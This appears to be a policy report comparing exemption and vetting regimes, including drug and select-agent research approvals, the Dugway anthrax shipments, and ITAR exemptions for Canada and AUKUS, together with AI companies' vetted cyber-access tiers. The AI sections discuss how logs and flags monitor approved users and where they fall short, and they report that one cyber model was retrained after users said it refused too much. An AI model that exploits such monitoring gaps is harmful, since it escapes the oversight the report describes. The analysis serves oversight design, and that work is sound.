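### An illustration: 10,000 applicants

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people apply for access to a dangerous capability and five of them plan to misuse it. A check catches three of the five and refuses 1% of honest applicants. It therefore refuses about 100 of the 9,995 honest applicants and approves two malicious ones.

Only three of the 103 people refused are dangerous, so a reviewer who sees only refused files will mostly see innocent people. The check is still useful because it cuts the number of malicious users from five to two. Whether it is worth 100 wrong refusals depends on how much damage each malicious user could do and how easily honest applicants can get the decision reversed.

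A stricter check does not remove the problem. The National Research Council's 2009 report repeats an example from an earlier polygraph study, in which 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies.

The results depend on how sensitively the examiners set it:

| Setting | Spies caught | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | About 40 |

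Anthropic lets refused applicants apply again after seven days. If the three malicious applicants in the invented example reapplied once, and the check again caught 60% of them, about one more would get in. An applicant can't erase a criminal record in a week but can improve a forged test report, so reviewers should compare the new application with the old one.

The example also covers only the day of the decision. If one in 5,000 honest users turned to misuse each year, about two of the 9,895 approved would do so in the first year, as many misusers as the check let through at the start. A better entry check would not stop them.

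Real refusal rates are lower than the one in this example. The select-agent programme barred 18 people in 2024 and granted 4,210 approvals, which suggests a refusal rate of about 0.4%, though some people account for more than one approval. Dividing by the 8,902 people with an active assessment at the end of the year would give 0.2%, but many of them had applied in earlier years. The National Research Council's 2009 report lists 192 refusals out of 31,349 applications, or 0.6%.

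These numbers don't measure how many dangerous people the check stopped, because an old conviction for a serious crime can bar someone who would never have misused a pathogen. The National Research Council's committee noted that so few refusals could mean either that the check is too lax or that universities screen out unsuitable people before they apply. Nobody knows how many high-risk applicants there are, so the refusal rate can't show which explanation is right.

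Of the 192 people refused, 58 appealed and 22 won. At the time, appeals could only correct factual errors, so at least 11% of the refusals were based on mistakes. The committee recommended keeping the FBI check but also allowing appeals based on circumstances, such as how long ago an offence took place.

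## What do audits catch, and what do they miss?

To check that people follow the terms of their approvals, DEA investigators count drugs, select-agent inspectors visit laboratories, and State Department staff check on foreign buyers of American weapons. All three regimes also rely on approved people to report their own mistakes. AI companies can store every request and answer, which gives them a fuller record than any of these inspectors have.

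### Counting drugs and checking weapons buyers

To audit a researcher's drugs, DEA investigators start from an earlier stock count, add what the researcher bought, subtract what the records show as used, and compare the result with what is in the cabinet. Suppose a pharmacologist had 500 milligrams of heroin at the last count, then bought 1,000 and recorded giving 900 to rats. The cabinet should hold 600. If it holds 540, the pharmacologist has to explain the missing 60.

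Audits catch careless records and crude theft, but they miss a technician who steals a drug and records it as doses given to rats, because the figures still balance. Researchers must also tell the DEA in writing about a theft or significant loss within one business day of discovering it, but they can only report what they notice.

Nobody can count the copies of a missile drawing, so ITAR relies more on encouraging companies to report their own violations. The State Department may reduce the penalty for companies that do. A company has more reason to report a violation that a customer or former employee might reveal anyway than one that nobody else knows about.

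In the Department's own Blue Lantern checks, embassy staff contact or visit foreign buyers before the Department approves a licence or after the goods arrive. They can confirm that the company exists, that it placed the order, and that a part is where it should be. Officials pick most cases because something looks odd, so the failure rate is a poor guide to exports in general.

The checks also require a licence or an application for one. J. Reece Roth, the Tennessee professor who took drone data to China, had no licence, so the embassy had nothing to check. Even for a licensed export, a visitor can see that a part is in the warehouse but cannot tell whether someone has copied its drawings.

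### What select-agent inspectors find

The CDC and USDA carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when 230 institutions were registered, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Inspectors normally do a full inspection every three years, before a site renews its registration. Between renewals, they make shorter visits to check the riskiest parts of the work and whether the laboratory has fixed earlier problems.

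Inspectors grade each breach of the rules. The definitions and examples below come from the program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, and the shares for 2019 to 2023 come from its *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*.

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Share of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely to pose an immediate threat | The list of approved staff is out of date | 75% |
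| Moderate | Could become a threat | Nobody fully counts the stock when a lead scientist leaves | 20% |
| Serious | An immediate threat, or a sign that the whole system needs improvement | An unapproved person had access to an agent | 5% |

Biosafety accounted for 44% of the breaches, and security and record-keeping for 13% each.

The program highlights a fall in serious breaches from 6.7% of all breaches in 2019 to 3.6% in 2023, but the yearly count rose again in 2023. Inspectors found 56 serious breaches in 2019, 34 in each of the next two years, 12 in 2022 and 28 in 2023. Surprise visits may explain part of the last increase, because they rose from 4 in 2022 to 81 in 2023 while total inspections stayed at 198. However, inspectors found 34 serious breaches in 2021, when they announced every visit. The program also reports an average of 3.1 breaches per inspection in 2023, which would be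 the lowest in five years, but its own totals of 771 breaches and 198 inspections give an average of 3.9.

The internal watchdog at HHS, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), compared surprise and announced inspections from 2013 to 2015. Its *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017) reports that surprise renewal inspections found a median of 22 problems, against 13 for announced ones. In the shorter follow-up visits, surprise inspections found fewer problems than announced ones, 9 against 14. Only 11 of the 273 renewal inspections were a surprise, and the CDC had no formal policy for choosing them, so inspectors may have chosen sites that already worried them.

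Laboratories must also report every theft, loss or release of an agent. In 2024 they reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. Eight of the losses were due to record-keeping, and the laboratory recovered the ninth. Registered laboratories reported 83 of the releases, and unregistered ones reported the other 190. Unregistered laboratories include clinical laboratories that handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it. In all, 945 people received medical checks or treatment, and none fell ill.

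These figures depend on laboratories noticing and reporting incidents. HHS OIG found that 201 of 275 institutions had reported none in three years. CDC officials feared that some of these institutions were failing to report incidents and might be riskier than those that did report.

### How Dugway shipped live anthrax for years

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, produced killed anthrax spores for laboratories developing ways to detect and treat the disease. Detection tests need the spore's outer shell, so Dugway's staff used gamma radiation, which can kill a spore without destroying its structure. They took a sample from each lot and tried to grow bacteria from it. If nothing grew, they issued a "death certificate" and could ship the lot as harmless.

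On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live anthrax spores in a shipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016) identifies the company as a commercial laboratory in Maryland. GAO later reported that investigators had traced 575 shipments of live anthrax, sent between 2004 and 2015, to 194 laboratories and contractors. Thirty-one workers took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody fell ill.

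According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had prepared 86 lots but had only 33 left to retest, and 17 of those contained live spores. The total number of bad lots may have been higher, because the other 53 could not be retested.

Irradiation had failed to kill all the anthrax, and testing had failed to detect what survived. In *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), the record of a July 2015 House hearing, a Defense Department official agreed that the department's laboratories had irradiated anthrax outside the range that experiments had validated. The subcommittee's chairman compared this to microwaving a dozen cups of coffee for the time it takes to heat one.

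The test could miss surviving spores because staff tried to grow bacteria from only part of each lot. In a hypothetical lot with 20 live spores, if staff test 5% of the lot, each spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part. The chance of missing all 20 is therefore 0.95^20, or about 36%. Testing 10% of the lot cuts that chance to about 12%. Only testing the whole lot would give certainty, but that would leave nothing to ship. The Army's investigators also thought that damaged spores might repair themselves after a test, but nobody had studied this enough to know.

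### Why inspectors missed it

Inspectors visited Dugway, a registered site, every two or three years. The Army's investigators found that laboratories prepared extensively for announced inspections and tended to cut back their work with dangerous agents while inspectors were there. The inspectors read written procedures and looked at the building, but did not review the protocols for producing killed spores. Daniel Sosin, a CDC official, told the House subcommittee that the programme set broad standards and did not review laboratories' individual procedures.

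The rules also gave inspectors little reason to follow the material once it left Dugway. They did not cover dead anthrax, so the laboratories that received it did not have to register. Certifying a lot as dead therefore had much the same effect as the government's exclusion of the weakened Sterne strain, but Dugway certified its own lots without outside review.

Reading the protocols might not have been enough either. Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) reports that a Pentagon review in July 2015 found that staff appeared to have followed the protocols correctly, but that the protocols were deficient. An inspector who only compared Dugway's work with its paperwork would have found little wrong.

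The Army's investigation, which reported in December, was harsher. It found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced death certificates, and that a culture of complacency had existed since at least 2008. It recommended that the Army consider holding 12 people accountable, including two former commanders. But it could not show that any one failure had caused the shipments, or that better conduct would have prevented them, because the science was too uncertain.

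There had been warnings. The CDC and HHS's inspector general had looked into a similar failure to kill anthrax at Dugway in 2007, but word of it did not reach a central office in the Defense Department. In 2014 the CDC mistakenly transferred live anthrax between its own laboratories, but the Defense Department did not tell its laboratories to check their methods.

Physical testing revealed more. In August 2015, three months after CDC investigators spent three days at Dugway, the Army's team sampled surfaces there and found contamination outside the sealed equipment in one laboratory. The CDC inspected again and suspended Dugway's registration within days.

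### What changed after Dugway

The CDC asked Dugway and six other institutions that shipped killed anthrax to stop until it had better standards. *Review of Department of Defense Anthrax Shipments* (Sosin, 2015) reports that the CDC found no similar problem at the other six. After this and other recent accidents, inspectors put more emphasis on watching people work, for example as they put on and take off protective equipment.

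Laboratories must now validate and document their methods for killing agents, and review those methods every year even when they are not using them. Inspectors treat failure to follow a validated method as a serious breach. By 2018 the Defense Department had made progress on the 35 recommendations in the Army's report, according to GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018).

The Army also wanted to relax the rule that a single live spore brings a sample under the regime, since no laboratory can prove that a sample has no live spores. It suggested exempting samples with too few live spores to infect anyone. This would protect workers well enough but do less against theft, because a thief could grow more from a few spores.

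The failure at Dugway was one of several. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reports that the select-agent programme knew of 10 incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which a laboratory failed to kill a pathogen completely. GAO found 11 more. The total is unknown, partly because the form for reporting accidents did not ask about this kind of failure.

### Gaps in the regulators' own records

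The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Select Agent or Toxin Regulations* (2006) describes the office's visits to 10 registered institutions. USDA inspectors had already been to all 10, but none fully complied with the rules. Some had not restricted access properly, and some had inadequate inventories. The regulators also had trouble keeping track of approved people.

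The auditors then compared the USDA's list of approved people with each institution's own list. The lists did not match at five of the 10 institutions. In some cases the institution had not told the USDA that someone had left, and in others the USDA had been told but had not updated its list. An inspector with an outdated list cannot reliably spot a former employee who still has a key. The department relied on a mix of paper records and spreadsheets because it had no national database, and it twice sent information about approved people to the wrong institution.

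The CDC had different problems, which emerged from a 90-day internal review of its half of the programme that its director ordered in the summer of 2015. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, a summary of the results, says that 20% to 30% of final inspection reports missed their 30-day target, which delayed repairs. Some laboratories complained that inspectors varied in skill and approach. There was no common scale for how serious a finding was, and the word "release" covered both a spill inside a safety cabinet and spores escaping into the surrounding community.

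Officials have since fixed much of this. The programme now has a national database and the severity grades described above. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, it issued every inspection report on time from 2022 to 2024 and 88% on time in 2025, when a government shutdown delayed 19 of the 20 late reports. Faster reports would not have exposed the problem at Dugway, though, because inspectors weren't examining the process that failed.

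### What a complete AI log can show

Anthropic stores prompts and answers for most members of its Cyber Verification Program, and people can review whatever automated systems flag as possible misuse. This avoids several weaknesses of laboratory inspections. The company's servers log the work as it happens, so these members cannot tidy up before a visit or alter the record afterwards. The log also covers every session, while a laboratory inspector sees a few days of work.

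Select-agent inspectors did most of their 2020 inspections remotely because of the pandemic. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* (2023) explains that this shifted their attention towards plans and records. They found about as many breaches per inspection that year as in later years, but the highest number at any one site was 14, compared with 22 in 2019. One year's maximum is weak evidence, but it fits the programme's view that inspectors need to be on site to investigate compliance problems and complex buildings.

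AI logs have a similar gap, because they don't record what happens after an answer leaves the AI company's servers. Suppose a tester at the six-person firm from earlier asks Claude for working code to exploit a flaw in a client's software. The client has agreed to the test, and the log shows an ordinary request from an approved user. If the tester copies the code to a personal computer a month later and uses it against a former employer, the log won't record it.

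The log would show more if the tester had Claude run the attack. The commands and the target's address would pass through the company's servers, and a reviewer could compare the address with the client's. But the reviewer would still need proof that the target's owner had agreed to the attack, just as a filter would.

Flags are also less useful for approved members than for the public. A request for a working attack is a warning sign from an ordinary user but routine for a Red Team member, so a reviewer has to look for subtler signs, such as work at odd hours or a target that doesn't fit the firm's business. A reviewer also can't tell from a log who is typing. The group that reached Anthropic's Mythos model through a contractor in April reportedly used it for two weeks before Bloomberg revealed the access.

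Logs are most useful after someone discovers harm. At Dugway, a recipient found the live spores, and officials then used records to trace the shipments. Similarly, if a company finds attack code on its network, an AI developer with complete logs could search them for the account that generated it. The search would work best if the attacker had not changed the code.

### Members without logs

Anthropic keeps no log of requests from organisations it lets into the programme with zero data retention. Filters can still block these requests as they arrive, but Anthropic can't search them if an attack is discovered later.

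For now, Anthropic admits organisations that use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service only if they have a retention exemption, so these members are among those it can investigate least.

There are good reasons for the exemption, since a bank's security team may paste confidential code or details of unfixed flaws into its prompts, and a central store of such material would attract thieves. Anthropic plans to address this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. This could work like a laboratory's inventory, which stays on site, but a laboratory must let inspectors see and copy its records, and refusing is a serious breach. The value of customer-held logs will depend on whether Anthropic has a similar right and whether customers can delete or change the logs.

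Outsiders have little way to judge how well Anthropic's monitoring works. The select-agent programme publishes yearly counts of its inspections, losses, releases and suspensions, but Anthropic's programme rules give no figures for flags, reviews or members removed. A published count of zero would be hard to interpret without knowing how many members had logs to review.

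## Why do exemptions widen or narrow over time?

Exemptions tend to widen slowly, then narrow suddenly in response to a theft, a leak or a string of criminal cases. They widen as one user reads a vague rule generously, nobody objects, and others do the same. Refused applicants and frustrated members also lobby for looser terms. Officials renew an approval because they renewed it last time, or let someone approved for one kind of work add another.

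Officials sometimes widen an exemption deliberately, as when they extend one that works and add safeguards to match. Exemptions can also widen through drift, without a new decision about the risk. Both have happened with the American rules on sending weapons technology to Canada.

### How exporters read the Canadian exemption

American companies have been able to send many unclassified military goods to Canada without a licence since at least 1954, when the exemption first appeared in the regulations. The two countries had agreed in 1941 to share arms production and wanted to integrate their defence industries.

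GAO's *Defense Trade* (2002) describes how the exemption worked. A company registered with the State Department and decided for itself whether its goods qualified. In most cases it also got written confirmation that the buyer would use them for a permitted purpose, and it had to warn the buyer not to re-export the goods without American approval. No official reviewed the deal before the goods reached the border.

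Before 1999, some companies sent technical data to Canadian suppliers so that the suppliers could make parts for them, believing that the exemption allowed it. State Department officials said that these companies had needed approval. When the Department spelled this out in April 1999, a number of companies reported themselves for sending data without approval. This is a clear case of drift, because nobody had decided to exempt this work.

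Officials also applied the exemption inconsistently. Customs inspectors stopped one exporter of smokeless gunpowder several times and asked the State Department whether the exemption applied. The Department said yes twice, but the next time it said that the powder fell under missile controls and needed a licence. It required another company shipping the same type of powder to have a licence on one occasion but not on another.

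The Department replied that Customs sent it about 1,500 urgent queries a year, often with incomplete information, and that its answers were quick advice. An exporter who disagreed could ask for a formal ruling. The Department also saw nothing wrong with some companies using the exemption while others applied for licences, and said that companies that preferred a licence "ought not be discouraged". That is a fair defence of letting companies choose, but it doesn't help an exporter who gets conflicting answers about the same powder.

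### The diversions and the 1999 tightening

By 1999 the State Department had linked 19 criminal investigations and seizures to the exemption. In one, an American defence company sent parts, data and manuals to its own factory in Canada. The factory built communication systems for Pakistan and trained Pakistan's army to use them, although the Department had already refused to allow such sales. In another, a Chinese national set up a Canadian company, used the exemption to buy a long-range infrared camera, sent it to China and then ordered 400 more. Fifty-eight armoured vehicles that the United States had sold to Canada's armed forces ended up in Iran.

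GAO counted three completed diversions, to China, Iran and Pakistan. The other 16 cases were attempted diversions or technical breaches, and some had little to do with the exemption. In one, officials seized fighter-jet parts passing through the United States from Canada to New Zealand. The Department had compiled the list to support a change in the rules, and no central database recorded which companies used the exemption. The cases are therefore examples of what could go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it did.

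The 23 self-reports from companies are better evidence that the exemption had become too loose. A few companies admitted supplying technical manuals and software support without approval. After consulting the Defense Department, the State Department concluded that it would probably have refused them licences. One of the 23 was barred from exporting altogether, and came forward only after investigators contacted it.

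On 12 April 1999 the State Department published *Amendments to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations*, which took effect the same day. The amendments removed all firearms and their ammunition from the exemption, along with most missiles, military satellites and stealth technology. Companies already doing work that now needed a licence had 30 days to apply for one or stop. The Department invited comments only after the rule was in force.

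Part of the change came from a regional campaign against gun trafficking. For the rest, the Department cited a rise in self-reported violations and the use of the exemption by unregistered companies. It also said that without licences it had no documents to review important deals or trace diverted goods. The change followed several years of accumulating evidence rather than a single scandal, and exporters then had a month to adjust.

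### How Canada got much of the exemption back

The two governments spent more than two years negotiating a replacement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), they announced in October 1999 that Canada would strengthen its export controls if the United States revised its own. Canada extended its controls to everything on the US Munitions List, began registering the firms that could receive American goods, and required American approval before anyone re-exported those goods. The new exemption took effect on 30 May 2001.

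| | 1994 rules | April 1999 | May 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Exempt, except automatic weapons not meant for Canadian governments | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Missiles and rockets | Exempt, except nuclear delivery systems | Licence needed | Exempt, unless an international missile-control agreement covers them |
| Infrared detectors | Exempt | Exempt | Licence needed |
| Who could receive goods | Canadian citizens | Canadian citizens, with written proof of the end use | Canadian authorities and registered firms |

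Three of the 19 cases involved Chinese buyers seeking infrared equipment, so the new rule on infrared detectors looks like a response to them.

The State Department's *Exports to Canada* (2001) explains that the new exemption covered more kinds of goods but fewer recipients. The old exemption ended the day the new one began, so an American company needed a licence to supply any Canadian partner that had not registered. At registered firms, only Canadian nationals, including dual nationals, and permanent residents could have access. Canada did not require temporary workers to register, but the Department warned that this did not make them eligible. The expansion was deliberate and came with new safeguards, the most important of which was a public list that exporters could check before shipping.

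The new wording led to new disagreements. Exporters had to report twice a year on their activities "under this section". Two companies took this to mean only services, because the phrase appeared in a paragraph about services, while another reported its goods and data as well. The Department said the fuller report was correct. Until it corrected the other two companies, it received reports on only part of the trade it had exempted.

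GAO drew three lessons for any new exemption. The governments should agree in advance which items it covers and who may have them, check regularly whether it is working, and have people who can enforce it. Enforcement was the weakest point in 2002, when Customs inspected less than 1% of exports and only about 400 of its 7,500 inspectors worked on them. One port had a single full-time export inspector, and nobody inspected exports there when that person was off duty.

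### The newer exemption for Australia and Britain

The United States, Australia and Britain formed a security partnership called AUKUS in 2021. They wanted to share submarines and other advanced military technology, but export licensing slowed them down. Congress ordered an exemption from licensing, on condition that the President first certify that the two allies' export controls were comparable to American ones. The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that the controls were comparable, and the exemption, section 126.7 of ITAR, took effect on 1 September.

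The section follows much of GAO's advice. American companies must be registered and eligible to export. Australian and British companies must become Authorised Users by accepting compliance terms and passing a review that involves their own government. All goods must stay within the three countries, and the Excluded Technology List names items that still need a licence. The Department has promised to review that list every year for the first five years.

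More than 700 Australian and British entities had enrolled by December 2025, according to the State Department's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). The Department also checked licence requests for the two countries over three months and found that the excluded list ruled out about 18% of them. The other 82% could still be ineligible for another reason, such as a recipient who had not enrolled. Applicants whose technology was on the list got a decision in 16.6 days on average, because the law also created a faster licensing track.

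Enrolment doesn't show how much trade goes through the exemption, and the rule gives no count of shipments. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, surveyed its members after a year and found that they were using the exemption but complained about the length of the excluded list and the limits on re-export. British firms sounded less satisfied. Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025) reports that the MP Fred Thomas said at a parliamentary hearing that firms were telling the committee an approved list existed but they "still cannot really do anything".

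Complaints like these push an exemption wider, and they had worked before. The United States had already exempted some trade with both countries through treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013. The Aerospace Industries Association (2024) argued that companies rarely used those exemptions because the conditions were too strict, and warned that the new one could also be rarely used. The association's members would profit from looser rules, but low use is still evidence that an exemption isn't working.

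Commenters asked the State Department to extend the exemption to work outside the three countries. The Department said the law didn't allow that, but added a separate exemption for contractors who support the three armed forces on site. The new exemption applies only to goods that originally left the United States under a licence or other approval. The Department rejected proposals to include Canada and to let exporters interpret the missile-control rules themselves. It reasoned that an exporter's mistake on a licence application does little damage because an official checks it, while a mistake under an exemption sends the item abroad without that check. The same missile rules had been the central issue in the gunpowder dispute 20 years earlier.

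Governments can also widen an exemption without changing its text, by encouraging companies to use it. On 18 February 2026, American and Australian officials exchanged letters about using existing exemptions as much as possible. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment* (2026), which the two governments wrote together, tells companies to use exemptions rather than default to licence applications, and to apply them "consistently and confidently". In 2002, by contrast, the State Department was content for cautious companies to keep applying for licences.

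This is a public decision, so it isn't drift. But it could cause drift if it encourages companies to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. There will be doubtful cases because the three governments' excluded lists do not match.

### Temporary measures that officials keep renewing

In 2014 the State Department reworded the Munitions List entry for military electronics, then realised that exporters might read the new wording as releasing some intelligence-analysis software from control. In July 2015 it restored the old scope for about six months while it worked on a permanent fix, and it has renewed the temporary wording ever since. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extends it to August 2028, 13 years after it began, for the original reason and because a wider review of the list is still going on.

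This renewal kept a control in place, and the Department was right to close a gap before anyone used it. But officials could extend an exemption the same way, by reissuing it each time without asking whether the original reason for it still holds.

Fentanyl-related substances went through a similar series of renewals. The DEA placed them in Schedule I temporarily in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress extended the temporary order several times while it considered proposals to make the placement permanent. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law on 16 July 2025, did so.

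The Act made the ban permanent but, as described earlier, also let some researchers start work 30 days after sending a notice. Congress could have made either change alone. Making both addressed the concerns of police who wanted certainty and scientists who feared that a permanent ban would stop research on overdose treatments.

Congress made this expansion deliberately, but the safeguards depend on the DEA reading the notices it receives. The Act lets staff work under a colleague's registration if the colleague sends the DEA their names and the DEA doesn't object within 30 days. A laboratory could therefore grow from two people to 20 without the DEA actively approving any of the new staff. The DEA would at least have their names on file, which the State Department did not have for users of the Canadian exemption. There is no sign yet that researchers have abused this route, and as of July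 2026 few seemed able to use it.

### Changes to the select-agent list

The select-agent programme has a stronger defence against drift, because the 2002 law requires the government to review and republish its list at least every two years. In 2021, without waiting for an accident, officials added a group of artificial viruses made by giving the virus that causes COVID-19 genes that made the earlier SARS virus dangerous. They have also removed agents, including, in 2024, three *Brucella* species that many laboratories held.

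Even with regular review, officials may tighten restrictions more often than they loosen them. They have added agents to the Tier 1 list but never removed one. Wrongly removing an agent could lead to a disaster that the public would blame on them, while wrongly listing one mostly takes up scientists' time.

Excluding weakened strains widens exemptions in a different way. The exclusion for the Sterne strain of anthrax rests on measurements of that strain alone, so anyone who wants to exclude a similar strain must request a new decision.

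Dugway itself certified that the anthrax spores it shipped were dead, so its shipments had no such limit. Some of them contained live bacteria, even though the official wording stayed the same for years.

### Anthropic: from one level to three

The AI programmes have changed more in eight months than the Canadian exemption did in some decades. In April 2026 Anthropic had two separate programmes. Project Glasswing gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expanded it in June. The Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams fewer blocks on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, all at the same level of access.

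On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into three tiers. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the case for the merger. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were critical or high-severity. Anthropic expects the total to be at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

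These numbers are a good argument for giving more defenders access, but they don't measure misuse, and Anthropic gave no matching figure for it. In April, Mythos had been too dangerous for anyone outside a short list of chosen partners, but by October an individual researcher with a paid plan could apply for it.

The expansion came with new safeguards, including security controls for each tier, but some of the controls took effect after access began. Anthropic gave Defense members until 15 December, ten weeks after the launch, to meet the full sign-in requirements.

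Anthropic was less careful with its existing members. Glasswing partners moved into Specialized Access, the tier for testing critical systems such as power grids, without needing reapproval for current models, while new applicants have to pass the joint review with the US government. If a partner joined in April to look for bugs in its own web browser, it now has permission for work it never asked to do, unless Anthropic reviewed its access again.

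This is the clearest case in the AI programmes of an old approval coming to cover new uses. There are reasons to think the risk is modest. The partners include some of the world's largest technology companies, Anthropic had watched them use Mythos for months, and making them all reapply would have interrupted urgent repairs. Anthropic also announced the transfer openly, so it widened the group's access deliberately, but it did not make a new decision about each member.

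The programme has kept growing since then. In early October, companies that wanted to build Claude into a security product could only register their interest, but Anthropic now takes applications for some defensive products.

### OpenAI: wider for users, narrower for new models

OpenAI began with a vetting scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI launched Daybreak in June 2026 and made the scheme part of it. Daybreak also included tools for finding and fixing flaws, and a partner programme for security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco. In August, OpenAI split access into Blue and Red and expanded the partner programme so that more companies could put its models into services they sell.

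User complaints helped drive the August change. Researchers already approved by OpenAI told the company that its less restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, still refused too much of their work. OpenAI trained the successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and the share of advanced security requests completed rose from 57.3% to 95.0%. The same kind of approval then let members do far more.

An exemption can widen without a new rule, which makes the change harder to notice. When the DEA approves a study of heroin, the drug stays the same all year. An AI company, however, can replace the model behind an approval every few months, and each replacement may be more capable or more willing to help. The same approval can therefore come to cover attacks that were impossible when the company granted it.

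Anthropic's tiers automatically include "new models moving forward", while OpenAI limits what Blue members can do with its newest models and requires a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Defenders have reason to prefer Anthropic's approach, since an approval that excludes the newest models becomes less useful with every release. But OpenAI's approach requires the company to decide again when the risk changes, as officials did under the Canadian exemption when they began requiring licences for infrared detectors.

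OpenAI has also deliberately widened access in biology. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the company's offer to pay for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, to build defences against disease. OpenAI opened the scheme to qualified applicants worldwide and extended access to selected American and allied government bodies. The first users include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines. OpenAI says it will keep suitable controls in place but announces no new ones for the larger group, so the expansion relies on the safeguards it already had.

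US export restrictions in June led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone, the sharpest narrowing of an AI programme so far.

### Why drift is hard to find

Most of the recorded changes were deliberate. Officials or companies announced them, gave reasons and usually added conditions. The strongest evidence of drift comes from Dugway, where a laboratory stretched the rules while the authorities weren't checking, and from the Canadian exemption before 1999, where exporters did the same.

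Drift is probably more common than the record suggests, because a generous reading of an existing rule, unlike a new rule, leaves no dated document and comes to light only when someone seizes a shipment or confesses. Exporters had used the Canadian exemption for about 45 years before the State Department acted on the misuse, and the department learned of much of that misuse from the companies themselves. The AI programmes are less than a year old, so the lack of known drift in them is little evidence that none has occurred.

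AI companies are better placed than the State Department was to look for this kind of change. Applicants to Anthropic describe their security work, and Anthropic logs the later requests of most members. If a firm joined to test web applications and most of its requests now concern factory control systems, a reviewer could see the change by comparing the application with the log, even if every request was lawful, and then approve the new work or stop it. This works only if the application is precise enough to check against and someone is assigned to make the comparison.

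## Who gains control of an exemption programme?

Exporters, scientists and security firms all press for looser terms, and officials sometimes agree because their arguments are good. Almost everyone involved in an exemption programme stands to gain from its decisions, so people often allege capture but can rarely prove it.

### How to recognise capture

Different groups can gain control, and each would leave different evidence.

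| Who gains control | How it could happen | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants and licence holders, who want looser rules | They pay for the programme, advise it or lobby it | Officials relax a rule for them against their own assessment of the risk |
| Incumbents, who want to keep newcomers out | They object to new applicants, or the rules reward experience that only they have | Officials refuse a newcomer who meets the standard the incumbent met |
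| The licensing body or its political superiors | Officials protect their own laboratories, policies or allies | Officials treat their own side more gently than outsiders in the same position |

A motive alone is weak evidence that someone has misused control of an exemption programme. It is much better evidence if officials decided two similar cases differently and the difference favoured whoever controlled the decision. The evidence is stronger still if they ignored their own written criteria, or if a judge or auditor with no stake in the result found their reasons weak. A bad decision is ordinary discretion if the official applied public criteria and gave reasons.

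### Marijuana for research

From 1968 until 2021, American scientists who wanted to study marijuana had one legal supplier, the University of Mississippi (Williams, *DEA Moves Toward Approving More Research Marijuana Growers*). The university grew the plants under a federal contract that the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) administered, and it could not ship any without NIDA's consent. Other growers could bid for the contract when it came up for renewal.

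Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied to the DEA in June 2001 to become a second grower. His sponsor, the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies, wanted to turn the marijuana plant into a prescription medicine. The association needed its own supply because it had to test the product it would later sell, and NIDA provided marijuana only for research.

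The DEA moved to refuse Craker's application in December 2004. *Lyle E. Craker; Denial of Application* (Federal Register, 2009) contains the agency's final decision and its arguments. By law, the DEA must limit growers to the number that can supply researchers adequately under adequately competitive conditions. The agency argued that Mississippi had met this standard for 36 years and that Craker's university could bid for the next contract. It also argued that a 1961 drug treaty required the government to limit research marijuana to the source it controlled.

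Mary Ellen Bittner, the administrative law judge who heard the case, recommended in February 2007 that the DEA approve Craker's application. She saw little risk of diversion, because Craker would ship only to researchers with a DEA registration and HHS approval. She found the supply inadequate because NIDA had refused marijuana to some researchers who had both, although the quality of Mississippi's marijuana was generally good enough. She also found competition inadequate, partly because the contract holder had to analyse marijuana seized by police, which a capable grower might be unable to do.

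Forty-five members of the House of Representatives wrote to the DEA in Craker's support, according to the ACLU's *In the Matter of Lyle Craker, A Timeline*. The DEA's Deputy Administrator nevertheless rejected Bittner's conclusions on the treaty and the public interest in January 2009, seven and a half years after the application. The agency refused to reconsider in 2011 (*Lyle E. Craker, PhD; Order Regarding Officially Noticed Evidence*, Federal Register). The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Craker v. Drug Enforcement Admin* (2013), ruling that the DEA's reading of the law was permissible and its findings reasonable.

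Mississippi clearly benefited. In 1999 the DEA had also given it a separate registration to extract THC, marijuana's main psychoactive compound, and supply the extract to a drug manufacturer. This is weak evidence that the DEA favoured one university over another, because Craker wanted to distribute the plant itself. The DEA read the treaty as restricting private trade in the plant but not in extracts, and it also barred Mississippi from passing plants grown under that registration to anyone outside the agency.

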